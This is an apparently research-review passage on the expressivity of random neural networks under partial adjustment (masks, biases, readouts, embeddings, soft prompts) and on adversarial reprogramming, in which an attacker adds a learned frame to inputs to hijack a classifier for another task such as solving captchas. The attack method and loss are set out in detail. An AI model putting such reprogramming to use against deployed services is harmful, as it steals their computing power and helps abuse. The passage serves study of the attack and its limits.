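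Kilcher and colleagues changed only the input, as an attacker who reprograms a network does, but they could search for a new input for each picture.

### Removing weights from a random generator

A random generator can produce convincing pictures from random inputs if someone carefully deletes most of its weights. Yeo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Find Strong Lottery Tickets in Generative Models?*, showed this with a generator of about 11 million weights. They left every weight at its random starting value and looked for a mask m, a list of zeros and ones that says which weights to keep. The pruned generator is

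G(z; θ ⊙ m),

where ⊙ means that each weight in θ is multiplied by its entry in m. The search works as follows:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, for example the top 10%, and set the others to zero.
3. Generate a batch of images and pass them through a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet.
4. Compare the mean and spread of their VGG features with those of real photographs.
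5. Use backpropagation to change the scores so as to reduce the difference, then return to step 2.

Yeo and colleagues ran up to 2 million iterations of this search. They compared the FID of the results (lower is better) with that of a generator of the same architecture whose weights they had trained in the ordinary way, using the same VGG features.

| Photographs | Trained generator | Random generator with 10% of weights kept |
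|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 9.52 | 10.93 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 11.52 | 13.32 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 17.32 | 20.21 |
| Ten kinds of object and animal (CIFAR-10) | 18.86 | 15.06 |

The pruned generator was slightly worse on three collections and better on the fourth. Doubling the number of feature maps in each layer improved its score on CelebA from 10.93 to 8.31, probably because a wider network offers more combinations of weights to choose from.

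The mask supplies the information about faces and bedrooms. With the same random weights, one mask produces faces, another produces bedrooms, and a random mask produces nothing realistic. The sizes of the weights hardly matter, since the method usually worked better when all the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign. Choosing 10% of 11 million weights can encode about 5 million bits, far more than He, Wang and Hopcroft's choice between random draws. The search for the mask used real photographs and a classifier trained on more than a million others, so it is a form of training, even though no weight changes its value.

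Masks can also help restore damaged images. *Optimal Eye Surgeon* (2024) recommends finding the mask before fitting any weights, and points out that the code for an earlier method used the clean image to find it. A mask found that way may already contain information about the clean image. Pruning also works for tasks other than image generation, and theorems describe when a random network contains a suitable set of weights.

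### What default random weights produce unaided

The pruning experiments also indicate how an unmodified random generator performs. When Yeo and colleagues kept 90% of the weights, the generator behaved almost like the original random one, and its images were poor. In a second generator, for faces, FID fell from 37.68 with 70% of the weights kept to 15.99 with 20%, so the images became realistic because the search removed weights.

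The wide-network limit helps explain why objects do not appear. Cheng and colleagues drew images from a random generator with 256 feature maps per layer and from the Gaussian process that theory predicts for it, and the two sets looked nearly identical. In a stationary Gaussian process, the covariance sets the typical strength of each wave in the image but leaves the phases random. A sharp edge requires waves of many frequencies to line up in the same place, and an object requires many edges in a particular arrangement. Waves with random phases line up this way only by chance, so typical samples look like clouds or blotches. StyleGANv2 has a finite width and a more complicated design, so the theory describes it only loosely.

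Default random weights capture some low-level statistics of photographs, as Ulyanov and colleagues noted. This is enough to make the samples useful for training a vision model. But the default StyleGAN's images differ from photographs in their spectrum and energy, and there is no evidence that they contain recognisable objects or scenes. In the experiments where such content appeared, it came from a target picture or from a mask fitted to photographs.

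## What a random network can do when only part of it is adjusted

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein wrote of the "potential richness" of untrained networks but did not define it. One way to define it is by the tasks a network can perform when most of its weights stay random and someone adjusts the rest. If W is the fixed random weights and a is the adjustable part, the network computes f(x; W, a). Its richness is then the set of functions it can compute as a varies.

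What a random network can do depends heavily on which part is adjustable. Researchers have tried adjusting the readout, the biases, a mask that deletes weights, and the vectors that represent a language model's inputs.

### Training only the readout

The oldest approach keeps every layer random except the last. Each output score is then a weighted sum of fixed features,

u₁φ₁(x) + u₂φ₂(x) + … + uₘφₘ(x),

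where φᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for the image x, and training sets only the weights u.

Xue and Roshan (2018), in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, made each feature by sliding a random filter across the image, keeping only the sign of each response, and averaging all the signs. They then trained a linear classifier on 100,000 of these features. It correctly classified 76.4% of new images from CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 99.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. They also list earlier results with random weights: 53.2% (2011) and 74.8% (2017) on CIFAR-10, and 99.46% (2009) on MNIST. They suspected that the earlier CIFAR-10 studies had trained more than the final classifier.

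With 100,000 features and only 50,000 training images, a linear readout can fit almost any labels, so perfect training accuracy means little. Accuracy on new images is more informative, and it kept rising as Xue and Roshan added filters, even after training accuracy reached 100%.

Adding a second random layer, by contrast, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.4% to 70.1% with filters 5 pixels wide. When Xue and Roshan trained only the readouts of a random ResNet-18 and a random DenseNet-40, two standard deep classifiers, both also did worse than the wide, shallow network. An attacker is much more likely to encounter a standard deep network than one with 100,000 filters in a single layer.

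Random features compare best with trained ones when few labeled images are available. With 500 training photographs from ten ImageNet categories, the random features reached 58% accuracy. A fully trained ResNet-18 reached 48%, or 63.7% when the researchers added altered copies of the training images.

The random features mostly record colour and background. When Xue and Roshan searched for the images whose random features best matched those of a bird, they found images with similar colours and backgrounds, but few birds. A trained VGG-16 returned almost only birds. After the researchers trained a readout on the random features, birds began to appear among the closest matches. The random features therefore contained some information about objects, but extracting it required labelled images.

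### Scoring generated images with random features

Random features are also useful for testing image generators. The usual tests, including the FID, rely on the features of a trained classifier. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), Naeem, Oh and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a random VGG-16. When they traded realism for variety in generated faces, scores from the two networks followed the same trend.

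On other kinds of data, the random network gave more plausible scores than the trained one. Density is high when generated images lie close to many real ones, and is about 1 for a perfect match. For generated handwritten digits that looked good to a person, density was 0.047 with trained features and 0.491 with random ones. Coverage is the share of real examples that have a generated one nearby. For images of spoken digits, it was 0.020 with trained features and 0.653 with random ones. The trained features came from photographs, so they probably suited digits and sound poorly.

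In *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2023) tested when features from trained and random networks agree. They compared two generators on each of five image collections, using two trained networks and four random ones. On four of the collections, the same generator scored better under all six networks. On the fifth, ADM-U, a diffusion model, scored better under both trained networks, while BigGAN, a GAN, scored better under all four random ones.

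An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. They either changed the colours of a set of photographs or replaced three-quarters of them with images from other datasets, then measured the FID between the altered set and the original. Only FIDs in the same row are comparable, because each network has its own scale.

| Network | Strong colour changes | Three-quarters of images replaced |
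|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained | 28.2 | 89.6 |
| SwAV, trained | 7.4 | 17.5 |
| VGG, random | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Swin, random | 459.2 | 32.8 |
| ViT, random | 229.1 | 19.9 |

Trained features responded more to the change of subject, and random features to the change of colour. The two should therefore agree when a generator's colour and content faults occur together. In BigGAN's images, they were nearly unrelated (rank correlation 0.127).

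Results also depended on which random weights were drawn. Across five draws, the standard deviation of a random convolutional network's FID was sometimes about half the mean or more, although no draw changed which generator scored better. The FID of random transformers varied far less.

### Deleting weights

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) used masks to delete weights from random networks for image classification. Yeo and colleagues later used masks on random generators.

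Their algorithm, edge-popup, also keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. For the weight w that connects unit u to unit v, the score s changes at each step by

s ← s − α · (∂loss/∂Iᵥ) · Zᵤ · w,

where Zᵤ is the output of unit u, Iᵥ is the total input to unit v, and α is the step size. The product Zᵤ · w is what the connection adds to unit v. If adding it would reduce the loss, the score rises. The algorithm also updates the scores of deleted weights, so they can return later.

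Ramanujan and colleagues tested this on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. In the random networks below, the weights in a layer differ only in sign.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random with mask | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101, random with mask | 13 million | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random with mask | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
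| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |

The best masked network matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 of similar size, but was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than a trained network with its own architecture. Its readout was also random. With Gaussian weights, its accuracy was 68.0%.

On CIFAR-10, masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. There are more ways to choose half of a set than any other fraction, so this range gives the search the most masks to choose from. With all the weights kept, the network did no better than chance. As with the generators, the mask supplies most of the information, since choosing which 30% of 69 million weights to keep can encode about 61 million bits.

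The scale of the random weights also mattered. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply when Ramanujan and colleagues replaced He initialisation with the older rule that ignores the ReLU. If a layer keeps only a fraction k of its weights, the mean square of its output falls to about k times its former value. Multiplying the remaining weights by √(1/k) restores it, and this correction improved the results on ImageNet.

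*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that masking a random network can approximate any ReLU network whose weights are not too large. If the original network has l layers, a random network with 2l layers and enough units will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that gives nearly the same output for every input up to a fixed size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the original network and the desired accuracy.

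The proof copies one weight at a time, using two random units for each. Suppose the original network multiplies an input x by 0.3. One random unit might compute 0.5 · ReLU(0.6x), which equals 0.3x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Another might compute −0.6 · ReLU(−0.5x), which equals 0.3x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Their sum is 0.3x for every x. In a wide enough layer, such units are very likely to occur by chance, and the mask deletes the connections that the copy doesn't need.

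Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every problem. They also showed that deleting whole units is much less powerful than deleting single weights. In a network with one hidden layer, deleting units can achieve about as much as training the readout. Neither deleting units nor training the readout can efficiently imitate even a single ReLU unit, because the number of random features or the size of their weights would have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

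Masks also work on transformers, the networks behind language models. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built several layers from one set of random weights by applying a different mask for each layer. The resulting transformers scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation tests in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Using pretrained vectors to represent the words raised the scores to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of what trained transformers scored.

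An attacker who could delete weights could probably also overwrite them, so masks reveal little about attacks that change only the inputs.

### Tuning only the biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, kept every weight random, including those of the readout, and tuned only the biases. Their main theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of m units,

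y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(Bᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where the weights aᵢ and Bᵢ are uniform random numbers between −R and R, and only the biases bᵢ are adjustable. Let h be any continuous function on a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For any permitted error ε and any failure probability δ, there is a width m for which the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ: some choice of biases brings y(x) within ε of h(x) for every x in the set.

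The proof selects useful units from a very large random supply:

1. By a classical theorem, an ordinary network with n hidden units and freely chosen weights can approximate h. Call this the target network.
2. If a weight in the target network is too large for the random range, replace its unit with α² copies whose weights and biases are all divided by α. The copies together give the same output, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c.
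3. Sample random units until they include a close match for every unit of the target network.
4. Switch off all the other units by making their biases very negative. The inputs and weights are bounded, so a sufficiently negative bias keeps a unit's output at zero for every x in the set.

The matching units keep the biases they started with, so the proof uses biases only as switches.

Williams and colleagues calculated that copying a network with one input, three hidden units and one output would take a random network at least 8.34 × 10¹² units wide. The figure corresponds to a 1 in 22 chance that a random value is close enough to any one of the smaller network's nine weights and biases, so all nine match about once in 1.2 trillion attempts.

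Much of this comes from the method of proof, which looks for all three units in a single block. Searching for each unit separately would reduce the number to about 36,000. Tuning the biases of the chosen units as well would leave only two weights per unit to chance, and about 1,600 random units would be enough. No such improvement would make the argument practical for images, because a unit that reads 784 pixels and feeds ten outputs has 794 weights. At the same odds per weight, the number of attempts needed would have more than a thousand digits.

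In practice, much smaller networks work. Williams and colleagues tested a network with 32,000 hidden units on seven tasks, each of which was to sort greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten categories, such as digits, items of clothing or characters from various scripts. They kept the same random weights for all seven tasks and changed only the biases. The network did about as well as a fully trained one of the same size on most tasks, and was significantly worse only on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They adjusted 32,000 values for each task, whereas full training adjusts about 25 million.

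In a comparison on MNIST using the same 10,000 random units, training only the biases reached 93.4%, while training masks that switch off whole units reached 91.9% and kept about 4,500 units. A bias can take any value, so it can shift the point at which a unit becomes active as well as switch the unit off. The two methods relied on overlapping but different sets of units, which suggests that bias training does more than the switching described in the proof.

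The scale of a network's weights can limit what tuning only its biases can achieve. Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, to produce a repeating wave. Tuning only the biases worked at the standard weight scale, but when the recurrent weights were 10% smaller, the network produced the first peak and then went flat. Networks whose weights were also trained were not sensitive to the initial scale, because training could change it.

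*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this kind of training in terms of activation codes. An input's code is the list of hidden units it activates. In a network with one hidden layer, a small change in bias bᵢ changes the output by aᵢ times that amount if unit i is active, and not at all otherwise. If two images have the same code, any small change in the biases shifts their outputs equally. Training can separate such images only by changing the biases enough to give them different codes, or by using an existing difference in their outputs.

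### Choosing how to represent the inputs

A transformer works on a sequence of symbols, called tokens. An embedding layer gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another vector for the token's position. The inner layers then combine information from different positions using a mechanism called attention, and the readout gives a score to each possible next token.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the inner layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the readout. They used four tasks:

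- Modular addition: add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- Retrieval: find an earlier label in a sequence and report the value next to it.
- Decimal addition: add two 10-digit numbers.
- Parentheses: decide whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

The networks had two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The accuracies are medians over ten random starts.

| Task | Readout trained | Embeddings trained | Both trained |
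|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training the input embeddings was much more useful than training the readout. With a fixed random readout, trained embeddings were enough for three of the tasks. In modular addition, they let the network memorise 68.3% of the training examples without learning the rule.

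Zhong and Andreas attribute these results to what they call subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings keep the network's activity within a few directions where the random layers already compute something close to the required function. For modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the embeddings, versus 42.0% in a fully trained transformer. The approach needs wide networks. With vectors of only 16 numbers, the random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one of the same width scored 97.2%.

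A partly adjusted random network also has trouble with tasks that need many directions at once or a large memory. Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers with 512-number vectors to imitate smaller transformers, and the error rose sharply when the smaller network's vectors grew from 12 numbers to 32. In a test of 262,144 arbitrary facts, a random transformer memorised 4.5% and a fully trained one 80.5%. Random transformers trained on simple children's stories wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. One with about 10 million trainable values predicted text only about as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million.

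In attention, the query and key weights determine how much each position draws on the others, based on the tokens there. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that transformers with random, frozen query and key weights matched fully trained ones on retrieval when the other weights were trainable. Transformers whose attention was random and did not depend on the tokens failed at retrieval, though they managed several other tasks. Random attention weights therefore seem adequate as long as the inputs can still influence where information goes.

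These results do not hold for every task or set-up. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared a frozen, random six-layer transformer with six frozen layers from Gemma, a trained language model. On copying, the random transformer had an error of about 0.30, compared with 0.18 for Gemma's layers. On addition, the errors were 0.38 and 0.21. On a third task, the random transformer's training loss never got better than chance in 50,000 steps.

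*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves a theorem about adjusting only the soft prompt, a series of freely chosen vectors that accompanies the input. For a transformer with one attention layer and entirely random weights, with probability 1, some soft prompt makes it reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values at known points and giving nearby ones more weight. The prompt supplies the known points, and attention does the averaging. As in the bias theorem, all the information about the task comes from the adjustable part, which here is the prompt.

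Zhong and Andreas describe their results as reprogramming a random network, but they had more freedom than an attacker on an image classifier, who can only change pixels. They could choose a separate vector for every token, and the soft prompt can contain any numbers.

### A pattern added to the input as a first-layer bias

Of the parts considered here, biases are the most relevant to an attack on an image classifier. The attacker cannot change them directly, but can add the same pattern p to every input x. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein call this pattern the adversarial program. If the first layer has weights B and biases b, it computes

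B(x + p) + b = Bx + (b + Bp).

The layer therefore responds exactly as it would to x alone if its biases were b + Bp. Conversely, Williams and colleagues describe biases as constant inputs to a network's units. Their experiments also used a fixed random readout, as an attack on an untrained network would.

However, the bias theorem assumes that each bias can change separately, while a pattern changes them all together through the weights. Suppose three units take input from a single pixel with weights 0.5, −1 and 2. Lowering that pixel by 1 changes their biases by −0.5, +1 and −2, and no change to the pixel can lower all three.

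With random weights, a pattern of d input values can almost certainly produce any combination of biases in a first layer of up to d units. It cannot produce most combinations in a larger layer, because it has only d adjustable numbers. The network with 32,000 hidden units had only 784 input pixels, so a pattern could not have reproduced most settings of its biases. Pixel values also have a limited range, so a pattern may be unable to make a bias negative enough to switch a unit off.

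A filter in a convolutional layer has one bias for the whole image, but the pattern changes the filter's response at each position according to the patch of pattern there. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the attacker can set 196,608 numbers, while the first layer of VGG-19 produces about 4.2 million responses. Away from the edges, only a uniform colour would shift each filter's response equally everywhere, as a real bias does, and the attacker would then have three numbers to adjust for 64 filters. A varied pattern gives the attacker far more freedom and can have different effects in different parts of the image, but those effects stay in place when the content of the input moves.

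## Reprogramming an untrained network: the first tests and the argument behind them

A pattern added to every input acts like a set of linked changes to a network's first-layer biases. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed that an attacker could use such a pattern to make six ImageNet classifiers count squares and read handwritten digits without changing any weights. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the digit task worked well on only one of the six.

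The imagined attacker wants free computing power and might, for example, turn a photo service's classifier into a captcha solver to open spam accounts. The attacker knows the network's weights but can only send it images and read its outputs.

### How the attack works

The attacker needs a way to turn small images into inputs the network accepts, and a way to turn the network's labels into answers to the new task. For handwritten digits, the procedure is as follows:

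1. Assign each digit to one of the first ten ImageNet labels. The choice is arbitrary, so 0 might become "tench", 1 "goldfish" and 9 "ostrich".
2. Place a digit of 28 by 28 pixels in the centre of an image of 299 by 299 pixels. The frame around it is the adversarial program.
3. Run the network and measure how much probability it gives to the label that stands for the correct digit.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the frame so that this probability rises on average over the training digits, then repeat.

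The frame is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M),

where W holds the numbers to adjust and M is 0 where the digit goes and 1 everywhere else. The tanh function keeps each pixel of the frame between −1 and 1, the range of the network's normal inputs. If X is the digit surrounded by zeros, y the correct digit and h(y) the label assigned to it, the loss for one digit is

−log Pr(h(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖².

The first term falls from 6.9 to 0.1 as the probability the network assigns to the right label rises from 0.001 to 0.9. The second term penalises large values in W to reduce overfitting, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

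Once the frame is ready, the attacker uses it for every digit, including new ones. Each query then requires almost no computing from the attacker, because the network does nearly all of it. The attacker sets about 266,000 numbers in the frame, and the digit fills less than 1% of the image.

### Why a linear network cannot be reprogrammed

Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that the attack depends on the network's nonlinearities. In a linear network, the score for each label would be

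v · x + u · p,

where x is the digit, p is the program, and v and u are fixed weights. The term u · p is the same for every digit. The program can make a label more or less likely overall, but it cannot change how the network weighs the pixels of the digit. For any program, the scores of two digits x₁ and x₂ differ by v · (x₁ − x₂). The attack could succeed only if the fixed weights happened to suit the new task already.

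A network with two ReLUs is enough to remove this limit. Suppose that x is a single number between −1 and 1, that the program has two pixels p and q, and that the output is

ReLU(x + p) + ReLU(−x + q).

With p = 1 and q = −1, the second unit is always off and the output is 1 + x. With p = −1 and q = 1, the first unit is always off and the output is 1 − x. Changing the program therefore reverses the network's response to x without changing any weights.

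### Results on six networks

The table gives the percentage of MNIST test digits that each network classified correctly after the attack. For the "shuffled" column, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits.

| Network | Trained | Trained, shuffled digits | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 96.5% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
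| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 95.3% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 96.6% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 95.0% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

The trained networks also counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy and classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 58.6% to 69.1% accuracy.

Two of the untrained results look like complete failures. The unrounded scores of Inception-ResNet V2 and the 152-layer ResNet are 11.35% and 10.32%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, of which 1,135 are ones and 1,032 are twos, so networks that always output "one" and "two", respectively, would get exactly these scores. The program probably hadn't made either network's output depend on the digit shown.

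The success of the 50-layer ResNet shows that random weights do not always prevent reprogramming. Accuracy fell from 93.3% on that network to 17.6% and 10.3% on two deeper ResNets. Depth may not be the only cause, since the 50-layer network's program was trained on 200 digits at each step and the programs for the deeper networks on 80.

The shuffled digits tested whether the attack relies on a resemblance between digits and photographs. Shuffling destroys the strokes and edges that a classifier of photographs might recognise, yet accuracy hardly changed and sometimes rose. The advantage of trained networks must therefore come from something more general than detectors for familiar shapes. This weakens the explanation that untrained networks fail because they lack such detectors.

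### Gradient alignment

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried to explain the difference between success and failure. They started from a linear approximation of the loss. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for image i with respect to the program's pixels, and g is the average of these gradients, then

loss(p) ≈ loss(0) + p · g.

With pixels limited to the range from −1 to 1, the best program sets each pixel to −1 where g is positive and to 1 where g is negative. This lowers the approximate loss by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g. The reduction is large when the program has many pixels and when different images call for similar changes. To measure the agreement between images, they defined the gradient alignment

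r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁).

Suppose two images have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). The gradients match at the first pixel and cancel at the second, so their average is (2, 0) and r is 2/3. If no two gradients have opposite signs at any pixel, r is 1. Zheng and colleagues state that perpendicular gradients are enough to make r equal 1, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and give r = 0.5.

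They tested 14 combinations of network, original training and new task, using 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images for each. They took the ten digits from HCL2000, a collection of handwritten Chinese characters.

| Original training | New task | Network | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 90.6% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
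| ImageNet | HCL2000 | AlexNet | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | HCL2000 | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| HCL2000 | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| None | MNIST | AlexNet | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| None | HCL2000 | AlexNet | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| None | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| None | HCL2000 | EfficientNet | 9.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

The attack did not change the accuracy of untrained EfficientNet and worked slightly better on untrained AlexNet. An AlexNet trained on Chinese digits was about as hard to reprogram for MNIST as an untrained one, so training does not guarantee success even when the old and new tasks are similar. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the attack works best when the network has learned a complicated function and the new task is simple.

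Across the 14 cases, accuracy correlated with the alignment measured after the attack at 0.98. The lowest alignments are close to chance. If the gradients of n images were unrelated, the alignment r would be about 1/√n, or 3.2% for 1,000 images. The untrained EfficientNet's alignment on MNIST was 3.4%.

The measure has serious limits as a predictor of success. Its correlation with accuracy was not significant when Zheng and colleagues measured it before the attack, which is when a prediction would be useful. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, called the later correlation unsurprising and saw no clear way to predict success from it.

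The attack failed on the AlexNet trained on Chinese digits, even though its alignment beforehand was 92.1%, the second highest of all. Before an attack, networks tend to put nearly all the new images into one or a few categories. Alignment may then be high because making the favoured label less likely would help with most of the images. A program that does this balances the labels without separating the digits, which is all a program can do to a linear network.

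Alignment after the attack can also be misleading. In a separate test with a smaller, 64-pixel-wide frame, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet reached 76.5% on MNIST with an alignment of only 7.2%. A small network trained on MNIST reached 45.3% on Chinese digits with an alignment of 13.6%.

### Text classifiers

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) adapted the attack to text. An attacker cannot add a pattern of numbers to words, so the program replaces the attacker's text with words or letters from the network's vocabulary. The replacement at each position depends on five neighbouring letters or words in the attacker's text. For example, to make a question classifier identify the origin of surnames, one program turned "Hong" into "sport cremat substance university is off". The classifier labelled this as a question about an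 entity, the label that stood for "Korean".

They attacked three kinds of network: an LSTM, which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory; a bidirectional LSTM, which reads it in both directions; and a convolutional network. Trained networks did better than untrained ones in all 15 combinations. But the untrained networks scored from 28.2% to 93.1%, and the highest score came from a convolutional network that sorted surnames into five origins, compared with 99.2% for the trained version.

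The program is a small trained layer, so it might account for most of the accuracy on its own. To check this, Neekhara and colleagues trained a single convolutional layer of the same width directly on each task. It scored 71.5% on the surnames, compared with 93.1% for the untrained network, so the random layers must have contributed something useful.

The results for judging whether Arabic tweets are positive or negative suggest that the program's size matters:

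| Vocabulary of the attacked network | Numbers in the program | LSTM, untrained | Bidirectional LSTM, untrained | Convolutional, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 letters | 0.4 million | 51.5% | 69.3% | 60.0% |
| 1,205 words | 5.8 million | 50.0% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| 10,000 words | 47.8 million | 50.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

A larger vocabulary gives the attacker more possible translations. With 10,000 words, two of the untrained networks came within 3 percentage points of their trained versions, which scored 86.8% and 87.0%. The single-layer model used for comparison scored 74.8%. The plain LSTM never did much better than guessing, so the architecture matters as well.

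*Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) used image classifiers to classify text. It gave each word its own small patch of adjustable pixels and arranged the patches into a picture. Untrained convolutional classifiers did significantly worse than trained ones on all six tasks. But an untrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had the highest accuracy of any network on film reviews.

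That task needs little from the network beyond adding up a learned value for each word, since a classifier that only counted words scored 88.5% on the same reviews. On two tasks with DNA sequences, where order matters, the untrained transformer did much worse than the trained one. Both text experiments also gave the attacker more freedom than the original attack did, because the program could treat each word differently instead of adding one pattern to everything.

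### The argument in steps

Elsayed and colleagues thought that their results on untrained networks might seem surprising, and gave two reasons to expect more success. One was the use of random networks as generative models for images, by Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues and by He, Wang and Hopcroft. The other was the wide-network limit. They did not set out the reasoning from image generation in full, but it seems to require these steps:

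1. Random networks can serve as generative models for images.
2. They could do so only if they had rich structure.
3. Structure that is useful in one way can also be used by changing the network's inputs.
4. An attacker should therefore be able to reprogram an untrained network.

The opening claim is true of the two cited works only in a weak sense, because both needed to be given a picture to match.

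### Image generation does not require a reprogrammable network

The linear example shows that a network can be used to generate images even if it cannot be reprogrammed at all. Feature inversion works perfectly on a network that only shuffles pixels, yet no program can change how that network processes an input. A linear layer can also support some texture synthesis, since Mongia and colleagues showed that its Gram matrix can determine the strength of every wave in an image.

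Real random networks contain ReLUs, so this does not show that the attack must fail on them, only that the image results are the wrong evidence. Xue and Roshan's finding that random features can separate digits is a better reason for optimism, but they trained the readout, which an attacker cannot do.

### Who may adjust what

The argument is weakest where it moves from one kind of access to another. The experiments differ in which part of the system someone may change and in how much a single solution has to achieve.

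| Method | What may change | What stays fixed | What one solution must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture synthesis, feature inversion | Pixels of one image | All weights | Match one supplied image |
| Deep image prior | All weights | The input, usually | Restore one damaged image |
| Classifier on random features | The readout | All earlier weights | Give the right label for every input |
| Masking | Which weights to keep | The value of each weight | Give the right output for every input |
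| Adversarial reprogramming | One pattern shared by all inputs | All weights, the readout and the label mapping | Give the right label for every input |

The reprogrammer has the least freedom in this table relative to what the task demands. For example, Williams and colleagues' theorem requires setting each bias separately, which a shared pattern cannot do in a wide layer.

Even in trained networks, information that is easy to extract with a readout can be hard to use by changing the input. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compared both routes on 12 image tasks with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A learned frame with a random one-to-one mapping of labels gave an average accuracy of 27.2%. Leaving the frame at its starting values and fitting a linear readout to all 1,000 of the network's scores raised the average to 68.6%. The fit used only the average scores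 for each category and the way scores vary within categories.

House numbers were an exception, with the new readout scoring 72.3%, slightly below the random mapping's 73.5%. A version that trained the frame together with a linear readout reached 82.1%, so changing the input can add something that a better readout cannot. The experiment did not include untrained networks, but it shows that inferring one kind of access from another can be misleading.

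Architecture also affects what an attacker can do through the input. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) used soft prompts to make untrained networks predict coin flips. The prompts worked quite well on a transformer but had very little effect on an LSTM, which agrees with the untrained LSTM's poor results on Arabic tweets.

For transformers, a theorem supports the argument's conclusion. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* constructs a soft prompt that works for every input, as an adversarial program must. The construction involves a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its values and the width of the network. An image has a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack on an image classifier would work.

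Some later researchers define reprogramming in a way that excludes random networks. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), for example, requires the new task to fit into the "pre-trained model's learned feature space".

### Texture synthesis as the closest parallel

Of all the image experiments, texture synthesis and feature inversion most resemble the attack, because they too keep random weights fixed and use gradient descent to change pixels. Texture synthesis is the closer of the two. It seeks a pattern with a required overall effect on the network, whereas inversion seeks to restore particular pixels. In simplified form, and with one layer in the loss, texture synthesis looks for the image x that minimises

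‖G(x) − G(x̄)‖²,

where G is the Gram matrix and x̄ is the reference texture. Reprogramming looks for the pattern p that minimises

average over i of loss(f(xᵢ + p), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is one of the attacker's inputs and yᵢ is the label that the network f should give it.

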